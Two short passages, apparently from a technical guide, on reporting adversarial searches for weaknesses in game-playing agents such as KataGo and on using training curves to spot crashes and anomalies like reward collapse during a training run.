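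Even a search that uses little compute can find a serious weakness, as the first attack on KataGo did. But as with the duality gap, a failed search doesn't show that no weakness exists, so a report of a failed search should give its length, starting policies and prompts. The effort a successful search took is also informative. Timbers and colleagues point out that a strong chess player with one obscure weakness and a player who always resigns are equally exploitable in theory, but the first is much harder to beat.

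Training curves take almost no extra compute and update at every step, so they are good for catching crashes. Reasons to stop and inspect the run include an invalid number, a sudden jump in the grader's loss, a reward that drops to zero, and a reward that becomes identical for every response. The curves can also show when to run the slower tests, for instance when the reward suddenly starts climbing faster.
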